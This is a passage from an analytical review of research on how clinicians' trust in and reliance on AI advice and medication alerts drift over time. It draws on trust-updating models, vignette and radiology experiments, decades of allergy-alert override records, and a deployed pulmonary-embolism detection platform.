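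Neither measure explains why trust moves. Models of trust updating try to do this by predicting each rating from the previous one and from what happened in between. In a simple version, trust moves part of the way towards 100 after a success and part of the way towards 0 after a failure:

> new trust = old trust + step × (outcome − old trust)

Trust can change more after a failure than after a success. Choudhury and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which people reacted particularly strongly when the automation failed. If trust moves 5% of the way to 100 after a right answer and 20% of the way to 0 after a wrong one, a trust score of 80 rises to 81 or falls to 64. After the fall, it takes 12 right answers in a row to get back to 80.

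With these steps, trust in an AI that is right 90% of the time settles at around 69, well below its reliability. A clinician who started at 90 would lose about 20 points over her first few dozen cases, even if the AI, the patients and the way she reacts to each result all stayed the same. A fall in trust ratings soon after a system arrives is therefore weak evidence that something has gone wrong.

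Another kind of model treats trust as a running tally, in which a starting impression counts as a few imaginary cases:

> trust = (right answers so far + imaginary right answers) ÷ (cases so far + all imaginary cases)

If a clinician starts as if she had seen the AI get 8 out of 10 cases right, a wrong first real answer lowers her trust from 80% to 73%. Once her tally reaches 950 out of 1,000, another error lowers her trust by only a tenth of a point. If the AI then deteriorates and gets only 80 of the next 100 cases right, her trust falls from 95% to 93.6%. Under the first model, with the same step sizes as before, the same deterioration would lower trust from about 83 to about 50. The two models therefore make opposite predictions about whether experienced users would notice an AI getting worse. Researchers can tell which model is closer to the truth only if the AI's reliability changes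 during the experiment.

The experiments that do change reliability suggest that neither model is complete. According to Choudhury and colleagues, Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust sometimes fell while reliability was improving, and that it was hard to rebuild after people had used a poor system. Both models also assume that clinicians find out whether each recommendation was right, but in a hospital they often find out late or never.

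### Do ratings predict behaviour?

Most research on trust in clinical AI depends on ratings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, 57 of which explicitly measured trust. Among these, 41 used self-reports, 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods, 17 observed behaviour and 6 used calibration metrics. Some used more than one method. Trust, confidence or willingness to adopt the system rose in 28 of the 57. Strong and colleagues warn that such increases don't show that clinicians rely on AI appropriately, and that the evidence is too mixed to establish how far stated trust differs from actual reliance. They recommend measuring ratings, behaviour and calibration together.

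Choudhury and colleagues collected trust ratings and decisions on the same cases. They recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant worked through one of two series of 21 vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional patients. For each patient, the participant read an AI diagnosis and recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then answered the trust questions. The screen then showed whether the AI had been right, and the participant gained or lost 10 points. The researchers deliberately made the AI wrong in 11 of the 21 cases.

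Participants rejected 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 50%, and 112 of 680 correct ones, a false override rate of 16.5%. These figures count 50 decisions not made within the time limit as rejections. Without those decisions, the catch rate is 48% and the false override rate is 13%.

Participants also rated their trust in wrong advice 0.77 points lower than their trust in right advice on the seven-point scale, after statistical adjustment. Choudhury and colleagues see a possible gap between trust and behaviour, because participants still accepted half of the wrong advice. But the gap may be smaller than it looks. In their model, a typical nurse with an easier case rated trust at about 4.8 for right advice and about 4.0, the middle of the scale, for wrong advice. Accepting half of the wrong advice is fairly consistent with a rating in the middle of the scale.

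The ratings were a worse guide to the quality of the advice than the accept and reject decisions were. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the adjusted difference means that a right recommendation would get a higher rating than a wrong one about 62% of the time. This is a d′ of around 0.4, compared with around 1 for the decisions. The comparison is rough, partly because people use rating scales differently, but someone with only the ratings would probably have underestimated how well these participants could spot bad advice.

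These are group averages. Choudhury and colleagues didn't test whether each participant was more likely to reject the recommendations they trusted less. Such a test would also have been hard to interpret, because participants rated their trust after accepting or rejecting each recommendation and may have adjusted their ratings to fit the decision.

Participants who reported more general trust in AI before the first case did not clearly give higher trust ratings to individual recommendations, after adjustment for their intention to use AI and other differences, though intention did predict the ratings. A hospital that surveys its staff's general trust before introducing a system might therefore learn little about how much they will trust its individual recommendations.

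*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, by Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), tests more directly whether ratings predict behaviour. In the first of its two experiments, 105 physicians decided whether to give a drug to a series of fictional patients, whom an AI had classified as highly or poorly sensitive to it. Afterwards the physicians rated the reliability of the AI's classification, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. Vinas and colleagues expected those who rated it more reliable to follow it more closely, but found no sign of this. Physicians' general attitudes to AI didn't significantly predict their treatment decisions either, though the result for positive attitudes was borderline (p = 0.07). The researchers suggest that people may hold automatic attitudes they don't report on a questionnaire. A simpler possibility is that one five-point question at the end is too crude to detect a modest relationship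 among 105 people.

### Do clinicians learn from feedback?

Trust did not change consistently in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, even though participants got feedback after every case and learning that the AI was wrong should, in principle, make clinicians better at judging it. Trust fell by about 1.1 points over the 21 cases in one series and stayed flat in the other. The two series differed in their patients, the order of the errors after the eighth case, and the time participants were given, so the researchers could not tell which of these differences mattered.

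Both series began with four correct recommendations followed by a wrong one. In the first series, average trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over the four correct recommendations, then dropped to 3.56 on the wrong one. Participants gave this low rating before they learned that the AI was wrong, so they must have been reacting to the recommendation or the patient's case. The drop is therefore not evidence of the sharp reaction to failure that updating models describe.

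Choudhury and colleagues found that trust in each recommendation was related to trust in the one before. People may carry their impressions from case to case, or some people may simply give higher ratings than others. The analysis used the previous rating to predict the next one, but not whether the previous recommendation had turned out to be wrong, so it doesn't show how much trust falls after a wrong recommendation.

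They also modelled the trend in trust but not in acceptance, though their counts allow a partial check. On the fifth case, 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation. Acceptance averaged 51% over the next ten wrong recommendations. Participants had lost points for their mistakes, so one would expect acceptance to fall if they were learning to spot errors. But the later errors may have been more plausible, and a single case is an unreliable baseline. On the seventeenth case, when both series returned to a right recommendation, 78% of participants accepted it, compared with 84% acceptance for all the right advice in the experiment.

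Vinas and colleagues let physicians judge the AI from patients' outcomes. Each physician saw 60 patients with a fictional disease, 30 in each of the AI's two classes, and learned after every decision whether the patient had recovered. The AI's classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both classes recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with another 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

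| | Patients classed as highly sensitive | Patients classed as poorly sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: judged effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: judged effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Physicians in both experiments gave the drug more often to patients whom the AI classed as highly sensitive, and afterwards believed the drug worked better for those patients. In the second experiment, they also believed a useless drug worked.

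This may be partly because following the AI produced evidence that seemed to support it. In the first experiment, the average physician treated far more of the "highly sensitive" patients than of the others, so about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who compared only these overall recovery rates would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated patients in one class with treated patients in the other. The same problem arises in hospitals whenever the AI's recommendation affects who gets treatment.

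Even a physician who made the right comparison would have had limited evidence. She would have treated about 27 patients in one class and 17 in the other, so the difference between their recovery rates would be uncertain by nearly 30 percentage points either way. If she had reason to think the AI was well tested, she could sensibly have kept believing in a moderate difference. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system may have been reasonable when physicians knew nothing else about the disease. This defence is weaker for the second experiment, where the average physician could compare about 35 treated patients with 25 untreated ones. That is enough to rule out an effect anywhere near as large as the ones physicians reported.

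The physicians may have learned something during the experiments. Vinas and colleagues report the share of patients treated over the whole sequence, so physicians could have followed the AI closely at first and less closely towards the end. The researchers also didn't include a group that saw the same classes attributed to a human. In their earlier experiments, members of the public made similar mistakes with classifications not described as coming from an AI, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to AI.

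A third type of feedback is a summary of past performance. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists to look for prostate cancer on MRI scans. In the first round, each radiologist read 75 cases, giving one diagnosis before seeing the AI's and a final one after. The second round, at least 30 days later, had 100 cases, 50 of which they had read before. It began with a page showing the radiologist's accuracy alone and with the AI, the AI's own accuracy, and how often changing a diagnosis after seeing the AI's had helped or harmed. The radiologist had to answer a question about these figures before continuing.

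In the first round, the radiologists were right on 63.2% of cases alone and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI alone was right on 69.3%. When they disagreed with the AI, they changed their minds only about a fifth of the time. The reported averages give approximate values for Schemmer and colleagues' two measures. Relative AI reliance was about 26%, meaning the radiologists switched in about a quarter of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance was about 89%. This is strong evidence that they gave the AI less weight than its accuracy justified, although the AI was only slightly more accurate than they were.

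The feedback had little effect on how the radiologists used the AI. Their final diagnosis matched the AI's in 75.5% of cases in the first round and 78.4% in the second. On the 50 cases that appeared in both rounds, their accuracy with the AI was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all cases, the catch rate went from about 35% to 32% and the false override rate from about 20% to 18%, as calculated from the published averages. The radiologists may have become slightly more willing to agree with the AI, but they were no better at judging when to agree with it.

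Chen and colleagues' design cannot isolate the effect of the feedback, because they also changed the workflow in the second round so that radiologists saw the AI's diagnosis from the start instead of committing to their own first. Either change could have produced the small rise in agreement, or one could have offset the other. A control group that returned for the new workflow without the feedback page would have separated the two effects.

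It is also unclear how much the radiologists should have changed. In the first round, a typical radiologist initially disagreed with the AI on about 23 cases, and the AI was right on about 14 of them. If the radiologist and the AI were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 40% of the time. The pooled results for all eight radiologists were more convincing, but each radiologist saw only her own. The page gave only totals, so she could learn from it that she should follow the AI more often, but not on which scans.

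### Hours of cases and years of practice

Clinicians' habits can shift within a few hours. Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues (2025) had five radiologists use AI-written draft reports for 756 chest X-rays. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* says that the share of drafts radiologists approved unchanged rose from 54.6% at the start to 60.2% at the end, and the average time per X-ray fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. If each radiologist read all 756, each spent between four and five and a half hours reading.

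The rise could mean that the radiologists had learned when the drafts were reliable, that they had stopped correcting harmless differences in wording, or that they were checking less carefully. The fall in reading time fits all three explanations. A change in the mix of X-rays could also have contributed. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that radiologists approved 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the share of normal X-rays would have had to go from about 12% to 47% during the experiment. Hong and colleagues caution that greater comfort with the drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. They call for studies in real clinics to find out whether long exposure changes what radiologists will approve.

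The other experiments were about as short or shorter. The radiologists in Chen and colleagues' study read for roughly six hours over the two rounds. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' timed series had at most 45 seconds per vignette, or about 16 minutes for all 21. By contrast, the fall in dismissed embolism alerts described earlier happened between radiologists' first and second years with the platform. An experiment of a few hours can show how people react to a new system and its first errors, but it is much too short to show slower changes that might matter more, such as losing skill through lack of practice or no longer checking a system after months without noticing a mistake.

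Short experiments also need the AI to be wrong unusually often. Choudhury and colleagues could measure the catch rate with 21 cases because 11 of the recommendations were wrong. If the AI were right 95% of the time, a participant would have to read about 220 cases to see 11 errors. But people who keep seeing an AI fail have good reason to become suspicious of it, so the catch rate when half the advice is wrong may be much higher than the catch rate for rare errors in a hospital. The experiment's scoring also gave participants an unusually strong reason to look for errors.

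Clinicians also have less to lose in an experiment than in practice. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested physicians' responses to diagnostic advice on only eight cases because they feared that too few would finish a longer study. They acknowledge that a web-based task can't fully reproduce the risk of a real decision. A physician who wrongly accepts advice about a fictional patient loses some points at most. This might make her more careless than at work, but it also removes any fear of liability.

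Results also differ considerably between groups of clinicians. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their own study, in which participants accepted half the wrong advice, with an experiment by Küper and colleagues (2025), in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice in general. The dermatologists were specialists judging skin images, while most of Choudhury and colleagues' participants were nurses judging diagnoses that nurses don't usually make alone. A hospital therefore can't assume that a catch rate from a published experiment applies to its own staff.

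In experiments, unlike in hospital records, researchers can show clinicians the same cases and the same advice twice. A change in how much the clinicians rely on that advice is then reliance drift almost by definition. Chen and colleagues' 50 shared cases come close to this design. A hospital could give its radiologists the same set of cases every year, keep the workflow the same each time, and ask for an unaided diagnosis first to check whether their own skill had changed. Memory of the cases would affect their answers less after a year than after a month.

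The main difficulty would be measuring changes precisely. The AI was wrong on 15 of Chen and colleagues' 50 shared cases, so eight radiologists made 120 decisions about wrong advice in each round. With a catch rate of around a third, the margin of error for the change between rounds would be about 12 percentage points either way, and probably more, because decisions by the same radiologist or about the same scan tend to be alike. A hospital could detect the catch rate falling by half, but would probably need several years to detect a decline of a few points a year.

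## Override records from medication alerts

Prescribing alerts provide a record of real clinical decisions over many years, which the experiments lack. One Boston hospital has published override rates going back to 1995, and no other record of clinicians overriding a computer covers such a long period. These alerts generally come from fixed rules, not AI. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software compares the order with the patient's recorded allergies and other medicines and displays a warning if a rule matches. The doctor can then accept the alert by cancelling the order or override it by continuing. Over-reliance here means cancelling a drug that the patient could have taken safely, and under-reliance means prescribing a drug despite a correct warning.

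### What an alert log contains

A log usually records which alert appeared, who saw it and when, what that person did, and any reason they gave. The allergy log used in *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, by Topaz, Seger and colleagues, also records how closely the ordered drug matched the allergy. In a definite match, the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug itself. In a probable match, the drug belongs to the same group as the recorded allergen. In a possible match, it belongs to a different group that may cause the same reaction, such as a cephalosporin ordered for someone allergic to penicillin.

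The log doesn't show whether the alert was right, and it may not show what the clinician first ordered. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial of alerts for blood thinners. When an alert led a clinician to change a prescription, the record did not keep the original, so the researchers couldn't document the errors that the alerts had prevented.

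Even the logged action can be misleading. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, physicians needed a pharmacist's password to prescribe a contraindicated pair of drugs. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, found 1,449 alerts for such pairs in one year's log. Some physicians had clicked "cancel" to dismiss the warning, found that this cancelled the order, and entered it again. Others had cancelled, thought about it, and reordered the same drugs. When the researchers merged repeated alerts for the same physician, patient and drug pair, 170 remained, and physicians had overridden 111 of them (65.3%). A raw count would have treated many of the cancellations as accepted alerts, even though the patient eventually got the drugs.

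The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are often uninformative. In Hokkaido, nearly all were "others". In Boston, 31% were vague, including single letters such as "a".

Override rates also depend on what the software allows. Topaz and colleagues cite a comparison of two hospitals in which clinicians overrode 66% of severe drug-interaction alerts at one and none at the other. The second hospital's system didn't permit overrides of severe alerts, so its 0% rate doesn't show whether clinicians agreed with the alerts.

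### Two decades of rising overrides

Topaz and colleagues analysed 611,192 allergy alerts from two Boston hospitals between 2004 and 2013, limiting the analysis to the most common types. The override rate rose from 83.3% to 87.6%. In a separate analysis, *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) found that the override rate for opioid alerts reached 89.7% in 2013. The abstract gives a total of 342,338 opioid alerts over the decade, but the paper's tables give 355,179. In their review, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) describe a similar rise elsewhere, in a smaller dataset from Lin and colleagues.

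| Allergy alerts | Earlier override rate | Later override rate |
|---|---|---|
| One of the Boston hospitals | About 50% (1995) | About 80% (2002) |
| Both Boston hospitals, common alerts | 83.3% (2004) | 87.6% (2013) |
| Both Boston hospitals, opioid alerts | 85.1% (start of series) | 89.7% (2013) |
| Lin and colleagues | 68.6% of 105 alerts (2001) | 81.2% of 420 alerts (2006) |

Topaz and colleagues call the rise alarming and suggest alert fatigue as a cause. But the rise would count as reliance drift only if the alerts stayed equally good and the cases stayed similar. The hospitals made no major changes to the rules, but the quality of an alert also depends on the allergy list that the rule checks. If doctors keep adding doubtful allergies and rarely remove them, the same rule will produce more false alarms every year. Inpatient doctors told the researchers that they did not know their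 patients well enough to remove allergies from the list.

The mix of drugs also changed, but this can't be the main reason the override rate rose, because the rate for opioid alerts alone rose by as much as the overall rate. Opioids accounted for about a third of allergy alerts at one of the hospitals in the late 1990s and nearly half of the alerts in the 2004–2013 analysis, and clinicians override opioid alerts more often than most others.

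Repeated alerts could explain more of the rise. Clinicians overrode 77.4% of first-time alerts and 89.7% of repeats. If both rates had stayed constant all decade, an increase in repeats from 48% to 83% of alerts could have produced the whole rise. Topaz and colleagues don't give the share of repeats by year, but the annual number of opioid alerts grew more than fivefold, so a large increase in repeats is possible. Override rates can also vary with how many patients a department has and how sick they are, as *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes for one misfiring alert.

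The clinicians were still paying some attention to the content of the alerts. When a patient had a recorded allergy to Percocet, a painkiller containing the opioid oxycodone, they overrode only 37% of alerts about ordering Percocet but 98% of alerts about ordering one form of hydromorphone, a related opioid. The severity of the recorded reaction mattered much less. They overrode 83.6% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 86.9% of alerts about milder ones.

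### Were the overrides appropriate?

A high override rate is not a problem if most of the alerts are wrong. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) collected 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The share considered appropriate was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts, 27% to 87.5% for alerts about patients' kidney function, and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

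To make these judgements, researchers first write criteria for each type of alert, using guidelines, earlier studies and clinical experience. Pharmacists or physicians then compare the clinician's stated reason with the criteria and with the patient's chart. For example, if a doctor overrides a dose alert because the patient has taken that dose before, the reviewer looks for evidence of this in the chart. Reasons that promise future action, such as "will monitor", are harder to assess because the reviewer has to find out whether anyone took that action.

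Reviewers within the same study usually agree: Poly and colleagues report values of kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, between 0.79 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. But this only shows that the reviewers applied their criteria consistently. Two of the studies covered 2009 to 2011, and in both, clinicians overrode about 60% of drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 12% of the overrides appropriate in one study and 68% in the other, with high kappas in both. The alerts, patients and criteria may all have differed between the studies. A hospital that changed its criteria between two reviews could mistake the effect of that change for reliance drift.

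Another limitation is that most studies assess only whether overrides were justified, as McCoy, Thomas and colleagues (2015) found in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness*. This leaves out the alerts that clinicians accepted. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises an analysis of more than 150,000 allergy alerts. Clinicians overrode 81% of the alerts for hospital patients, and reviewers judged over 96% of overrides appropriate. Suppose the figure was exactly 96%, and that an override was inappropriate only when the alert was right. Out of 1,000 alerts, clinicians would have overridden 810, including about 32 that were right. If all 190 accepted alerts were right too, the false override rate (the share of correct alerts that clinicians overrode) was about 14%. If only 19 of them were right, it was 63%, and reviewers who examined only the overrides could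 not tell which rate was correct.

A framework by McCoy, Waitman and colleagues (2011), *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts*, avoids this problem by having experts judge the alert and the response separately. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Appropriate alert | Inappropriate alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Appropriate response** | Success | Justifiable override |
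| **Inappropriate response** | Non-adherence | Unintended adverse consequence |

Non-adherence is under-reliance on alerts, such as prescribing a drug despite a warning the clinician should have followed. Over-reliance, such as withholding a needed drug because of a false alarm, can lead to an unintended adverse consequence. Under the framework, an override of an appropriate alert isn't always a mistake. For example, a doctor may prescribe a drug to a patient who is allergic to it because no better drug is available, then watch for a reaction.

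A later study, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, used these categories for alerts that did not interrupt the physician's work. It found that only 7.3% of alerts were appropriate and that physicians responded inappropriately to 6% of all alerts. Nearly two thirds of the inappropriate responses, or roughly 4% of all alerts, were to appropriate alerts. Physicians therefore mishandled about half of the appropriate alerts and only about 2% of the others. The researchers suggest that so many irrelevant alerts had made overriding a habit.

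Overrides of allergy alerts seldom led to adverse drug events in the only study of patient outcomes that Légat and colleagues found. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) cites research linking inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of such events.

### Habituation, overload or irrelevant alerts?

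Researchers disagree about why clinicians stop responding to alerts. One explanation is habituation, also called desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert simply because they have seen it many times. Another is overload, in which clinicians already doing demanding work receive too many alerts to separate the useful ones from the rest. Changing an alert's appearance might help with habituation, whereas overload calls for fewer alerts.

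The best-known evidence for habituation comes from Embi and Leonard (2012), *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*. For 36 weeks, 178 physicians received alerts that a patient might be eligible for a clinical trial. They responded to about half at first, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, and the response rate then fell by 2.7% every two weeks. It was still between 30% and 40% at the end. Health Data Management's *Study* reports that physicians' referral rate fell faster.

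The decline is clear, but several things could have caused it. The physicians received only 907 alerts between them, or about five each, which is very little repetition. They may have lost interest in the trial, or learned that few of their patients were suitable. Embi and Leonard randomly chose which physicians received alerts, but the comparison group received none, so the study can't show how responses would have changed with fewer alerts. Physicians are also freer to ignore a request to recruit for a trial than a warning about a dangerous prescription.

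Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared the two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, covering about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, more complex patients or more uninformative alerts should have accepted fewer alerts. There were too many alerts to check by hand, so the researchers treated repeats for the same patient in the same year as a sign of uninformative alerts. If habituation was the cause, acceptance of a new reminder should have peaked early and then declined.

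Clinicians with more patients or visits did not accept fewer reminders. But acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, which would take an acceptance rate of 20% down to 14%. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The researchers found no consistent decline in acceptance over time for the six new reminders they could follow. Only one, about flu vaccination for older patients, peaked early and then fell, probably because patients seen later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

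Ancker and colleagues conclude that the results support overload and not habituation. The evidence against habituation is weak because it comes from six reminders and 46 clinicians. Those clinicians typically received over 4,000 reminders a year, so they may already have been tired of reminders in general when the new ones appeared. The drug alerts could not help settle the question either, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall any further.

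The link between repeated reminders and lower acceptance also has more than one possible explanation. A dismissed reminder may reappear at the next visit because the patient still hasn't had the vaccine. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then receive more repeats, so low acceptance could be the cause rather than the result. Clinicians may also override repeats for reasons other than fatigue. When they had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats for that patient, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it the first time, so many may have been sticking to an earlier decision. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which a simple overload theory would not predict.

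Override rates can also mislead when staff remove irrelevant alerts, because the rate can fall even if clinicians treat the remaining alerts as they did before. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff switched off irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists had overridden 93 of 100 alerts, and staff then removed 50 that pharmacists always overrode. If pharmacists treated the other 50 as before, they would override 43 of them, which is exactly 86%.

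A third explanation is that clinicians learn how often alerts are useful and respond accordingly. Ancker and colleagues mention *probability matching*, in which people act on a signal about as often as doing so is useful. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, reports that some participants felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on the alerts. These clinicians might override alerts at a high, steady rate, with no gradual decline in acceptance.

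### False alarms in allergy alerts

Masud and colleagues looked for false alarms without relying on the reasons clinicians gave for overriding. They examined all 101,492 allergy alerts shown to prescribers at a large Alabama hospital in 2023 and checked whether each patient had received the drug before. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of the alerts. For 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug, and for 52%, the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. The researchers suggest that the hospital could safely switch off between 52% and 70% of the alerts.

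The lower figure is easier to defend. In the other 18% of cases, the patient had received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, so that dose may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose doesn't prove tolerance, because the researchers checked only whether patients had received the drug, not how they reacted. Poor records add to the problem, since 30–50% of recorded allergies lack the details needed to judge the risk, according to *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling*.

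Doctors in Alabama accepted 1.2% of alerts for patients with no earlier dose on record and 1.0% of the rest. The first figure should have been much higher if they were overriding alerts because they knew the patient had tolerated the drug. They also accepted only about 1% of definite matches, compared with about a quarter in Boston a decade earlier. This doesn't prove that the doctors had stopped reading the alerts, because patients may have taken the drugs elsewhere and the two hospital systems differ in many ways. But Masud and colleagues raise the possibility of "automatism", in which overriding becomes automatic. Physicians in Alabama told them that they often knew when a false alarm was coming and chose a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default option.

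### How far this applies to AI

Fixed rules make an alert record easier to interpret than a record of AI use, because a developer can update an AI model and change the quality of its advice overnight. But the Boston series suggests that keeping a model fixed would not be enough to isolate changes in clinicians' habits. The hospitals barely changed their rules for ten years, but the prescriptions changed, and the quality of the allergy lists probably did too, so it is still unclear whether the clinicians' habits changed.

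A larger difference is that most medication alerts appear to be irrelevant, whereas a useful AI is usually right. This may be why clinicians overrode more allergy alerts over time, while radiologists using the embolism platform rejected fewer of its positive results. We would expect both trends if people learn how often advice is right and respond accordingly. Clinicians would then also risk missing the rare correct alert among many false ones and the rare AI error among many correct results.

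The override rate is a poor guide to how often clinicians dismiss correct alerts, just as it is to how often they miss AI errors. If 7.3% of alerts are correct, as in the study that used McCoy's categories, and clinicians go from overriding half of these to overriding all of them, the override rate rises by less than four percentage points. The rate in Boston rose slightly more than that over a decade, but that rise could equally have come from clinicians dismissing a few more false alarms.

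## Override records from deployed AI

Records of how clinicians respond to AI are much shorter than those for medication alerts. The record from the embolism platform described earlier covers about five years. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 scans of 84,640 patients, which 389 radiologists read between May 2012 and August 2024. The three largest of the eight sites, which supplied three quarters of the scans, started using the platform in August and September 2019. The other five joined between July 2020 and July 2022.

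### Linking alerts to reports

The researchers had to combine several sources because the AI's results and the radiologists' conclusions were stored separately. The hospital system supplied the scans, the signed reports and records of later events such as deaths. The vendor supplied the AI's result for each scan, the times when radiologists opened scans and signed reports, and data on whether the radiologist's cursor had hovered over the AI's preview image. National registries supplied each radiologist's gender and year of graduation. The researchers then matched names across these sources and used software to determine from each report's text whether the radiologist had diagnosed an embolism.

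An override in this study is therefore a mismatch between two records, not something radiologists logged directly. Misread reports matter most for negative results, because radiologists diagnosed a clot in only 1.8% of the scans that the AI marked as negative. If the text software misread one negative report in 100 as positive, more than half of these overrides would be spurious. Rejected alerts are less sensitive to such mistakes because they are more common, at 16.3% of all alerts.

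AI results were available for 53,880 of the 62,915 scans made after the platform arrived. The AI flagged about 5,700 of them, and radiologists rejected about 940 of these flags. They also diagnosed a clot in about 850 scans that the AI had not flagged.

The platform is designed to move suspicious scans up the queue before anyone reads them, but the vendor's timestamps show that the typical radiologist had already opened 99.7% of cases when the alert arrived, so it served mostly as a second opinion. Radiologists also tended to start dictating as soon as they opened a scan, so many had probably begun to form a view by then. If a hospital saved the draft report as it stood when the alert appeared, it would have something close to the first judgement that several reliance measures require, without asking radiologists to work differently.

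The cursor data are harder to use. The typical radiologist hovered over the AI's image for about a third of alerts, but a person can look at an image without pointing at it. The recorded hovering time was one minute for every radiologist, so it can't distinguish a glance from a careful look.

### Fewer rejected alerts, but no more diagnoses

The share of alerts that radiologists rejected roughly levelled off after the fall from about 30% to 12% described earlier. They disagreed with 2–3% of negative results throughout. The pattern was similar for emergency department scans alone.

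The increase in emergency scans, from 56% of the total before the platform to 75% afterwards, can't explain the fall. Radiologists rejected 15.9% of alerts on emergency scans and 17.2% on others, so even a complete switch to emergency scans would have lowered the rate by little more than one percentage point. Other changes in the patients could still have contributed to the fall.

The sites that joined later can't explain the whole fall either. The researchers counted years from the first rollout in 2019 and plotted a simple average for each period, so new sites entered the average partway through. By August 2021, it covered six sites, leaving out one with very few scans. If each site counted equally, the three original sites still rejected 30% of alerts, and the three newer sites rejected none, the average would be 15%. The observed rate was lower, so the rejection rate must have fallen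 at the original sites too.

The diagnosis rate hardly changed, which is harder to explain. Radiologists diagnosed embolism in 10.11% of scans before the platform and 10.25% afterwards, and the monthly rate showed no visible change. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans across the whole period. If it flagged that share every year, and radiologists began to accept an extra 18 flags in every 100, they would have diagnosed embolism in about two more scans per 100.

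The rejection rate may have fallen because the AI raised fewer false alarms. Radiologists confirmed an average of 8.9 flagged clots per 100 scans. If that number stayed constant, a rejection rate of 30% would mean that the AI flagged 12.7 scans in 100, and a rate of 12% would mean that it flagged 10.1. The rate could then have fallen even if radiologists judged every scan as before. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the platform's core functionality stayed consistent, but this doesn't rule out small changes in what it flagged.

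Alternatively, the patients may have changed. Doctors ordered many more scans over the period, and if the additional patients were less likely to have clots, a falling rate of real clots could have hidden a rise in accepted alerts. The share of scans the AI flagged each year would help separate these explanations. A steady share would suggest that the radiologists changed, while a falling share would suggest that the AI or the patients did.

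The staggered rollout offers another test. One site joined in July 2022, when other sites had been using the software for almost three years. If its radiologists began by rejecting about 30% of alerts, this would suggest that familiarity with the platform matters. If they began at about 12%, improvements to the platform would be the more likely explanation. The researchers would have to check which of the site's radiologists were new to the platform, because the average radiologist in the study worked at two sites. This should be feasible, since the site had only 19 radiologists.

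The vendor's changes to the interface complicate any such comparison. The vendor tied the alerts more closely to the queue and the image viewer, so radiologists may have accepted more alerts because the evidence was easier to see, which would reflect a change in the system rather than reliance drift.

Iversen reports 93.75% agreement on positive scans at Northwell Health over 18 months, which implies about 6% disagreement, so 12% is not a standard rate for this kind of software. The software, patients and counting methods may all have differed from those behind the 12% figure.

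### Differences between radiologists

The average rate levelled off, but the radiologists who disagreed most seem to have rejected fewer alerts at first and then more. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues ranked radiologists each year by the share of alerts they rejected. The rate at the 95th percentile fell from about 65% at the start to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. The median fell steadily from about 20% to zero. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have deferred too much to the AI at first and then gone back to judging more independently.

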